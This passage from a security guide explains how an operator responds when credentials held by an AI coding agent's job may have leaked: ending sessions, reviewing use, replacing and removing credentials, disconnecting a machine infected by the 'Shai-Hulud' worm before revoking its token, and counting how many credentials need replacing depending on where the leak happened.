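**Ending sessions.** The operator stops the agent, the sandbox and the process that renews tokens. Temporary cloud credentials need a separate step. Blocking every session of a role can interrupt other jobs, but AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how an administrator can block only the sessions with a particular source identity, a label that nobody can change once it is set. The host must have attached this label when it requested the credentials.

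**Inspecting use.** The review covers the period from when the key could first have leaked, which may be long before the alarm. If a thief used the key to create a second credential, that credential needs the same five steps. GitHub recommends saving logs and copies of affected files before cleaning up.

GitHub's rule is to replace a credential if there is any possibility that it was exposed. The operator should first fix whatever let the credential leak, or the new one may leak the same way. If the agent's changes started a build, the operator should also replace the secrets available to that build.

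**Removing copies** of a leaked credential comes last because it can't undo the leak. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* repeats GitHub's warning that a deleted file can survive in clones, forks, cached pages and pull requests. Copies may also remain in transcripts, container images and published packages.

### When to disconnect the machine first

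Revoking credentials first is dangerous if malware may still be running on a machine that matters. The August worm installed a program that tried the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. When GitHub rejected the token, the program ran a command that the attacker could change remotely. Marinho points out that nobody could know in advance what the command would do. Akamai describes a version from May that wiped the victim's home folder.

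Marinho therefore recommends disconnecting the machine from the network without switching it off, saving the evidence, removing the malware, and only then revoking the credentials. While the machine is offline, the malware gets no answer from GitHub, so it does nothing, and the theft stops as well. However, a thief who already has the key can use it during the cleanup. By the same reasoning, an operator could revoke the key from another device once the machine is offline, as long as nobody reconnects the machine before the malware is gone.

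Cleaning up after malicious code runs in a disposable sandbox takes minutes. The operator cuts the sandbox's connection to the broker, saves the logs, deletes the sandbox and revokes the keys. If the code ran on the operator's own computer, cleaning may not be enough. *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), an advisory from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, recommends rebuilding affected systems.

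### How many credentials need replacing

The example developer holds fifteen credentials, and the overnight job uses three limited ones issued separately. The number to replace depends on where the leak happened:

| Where the leak happened | Job with three limited credentials | Job with the operator's full set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the sandbox | 3 | 15 |
| On a separate host with no personal logins | 3 | 15 |
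| On the operator's own computer | 18 | 15 |

If a broker held the three keys, the agent may never have seen any of them. Replacing all three is still sensible unless the operator can rule out a fault in the broker. If the GitHub token was a one-hour app token, it will have expired by morning, leaving two keys to replace. A leak from the host may also have exposed the app's private key, which would then need replacing too.

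Fifteen is too low in practice, because two of the entries, the browser and the password manager, contain many other credentials. If the browser is signed in to 20 sites and the password manager holds 80 passwords, there are 114 credentials (20 sessions, 80 passwords, the manager's own password and the 13 other entries) before allowing for overlaps. At ten minutes each, that is 19 hours, compared with half an hour for three credentials.

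The last row of the table is higher for the limited set because the computer holds the three extra keys as well as the original fifteen. Limited credentials don't help once malicious code runs outside the sandbox under the operator's account, which can happen in the morning if the operator opens the agent's folder too soon.
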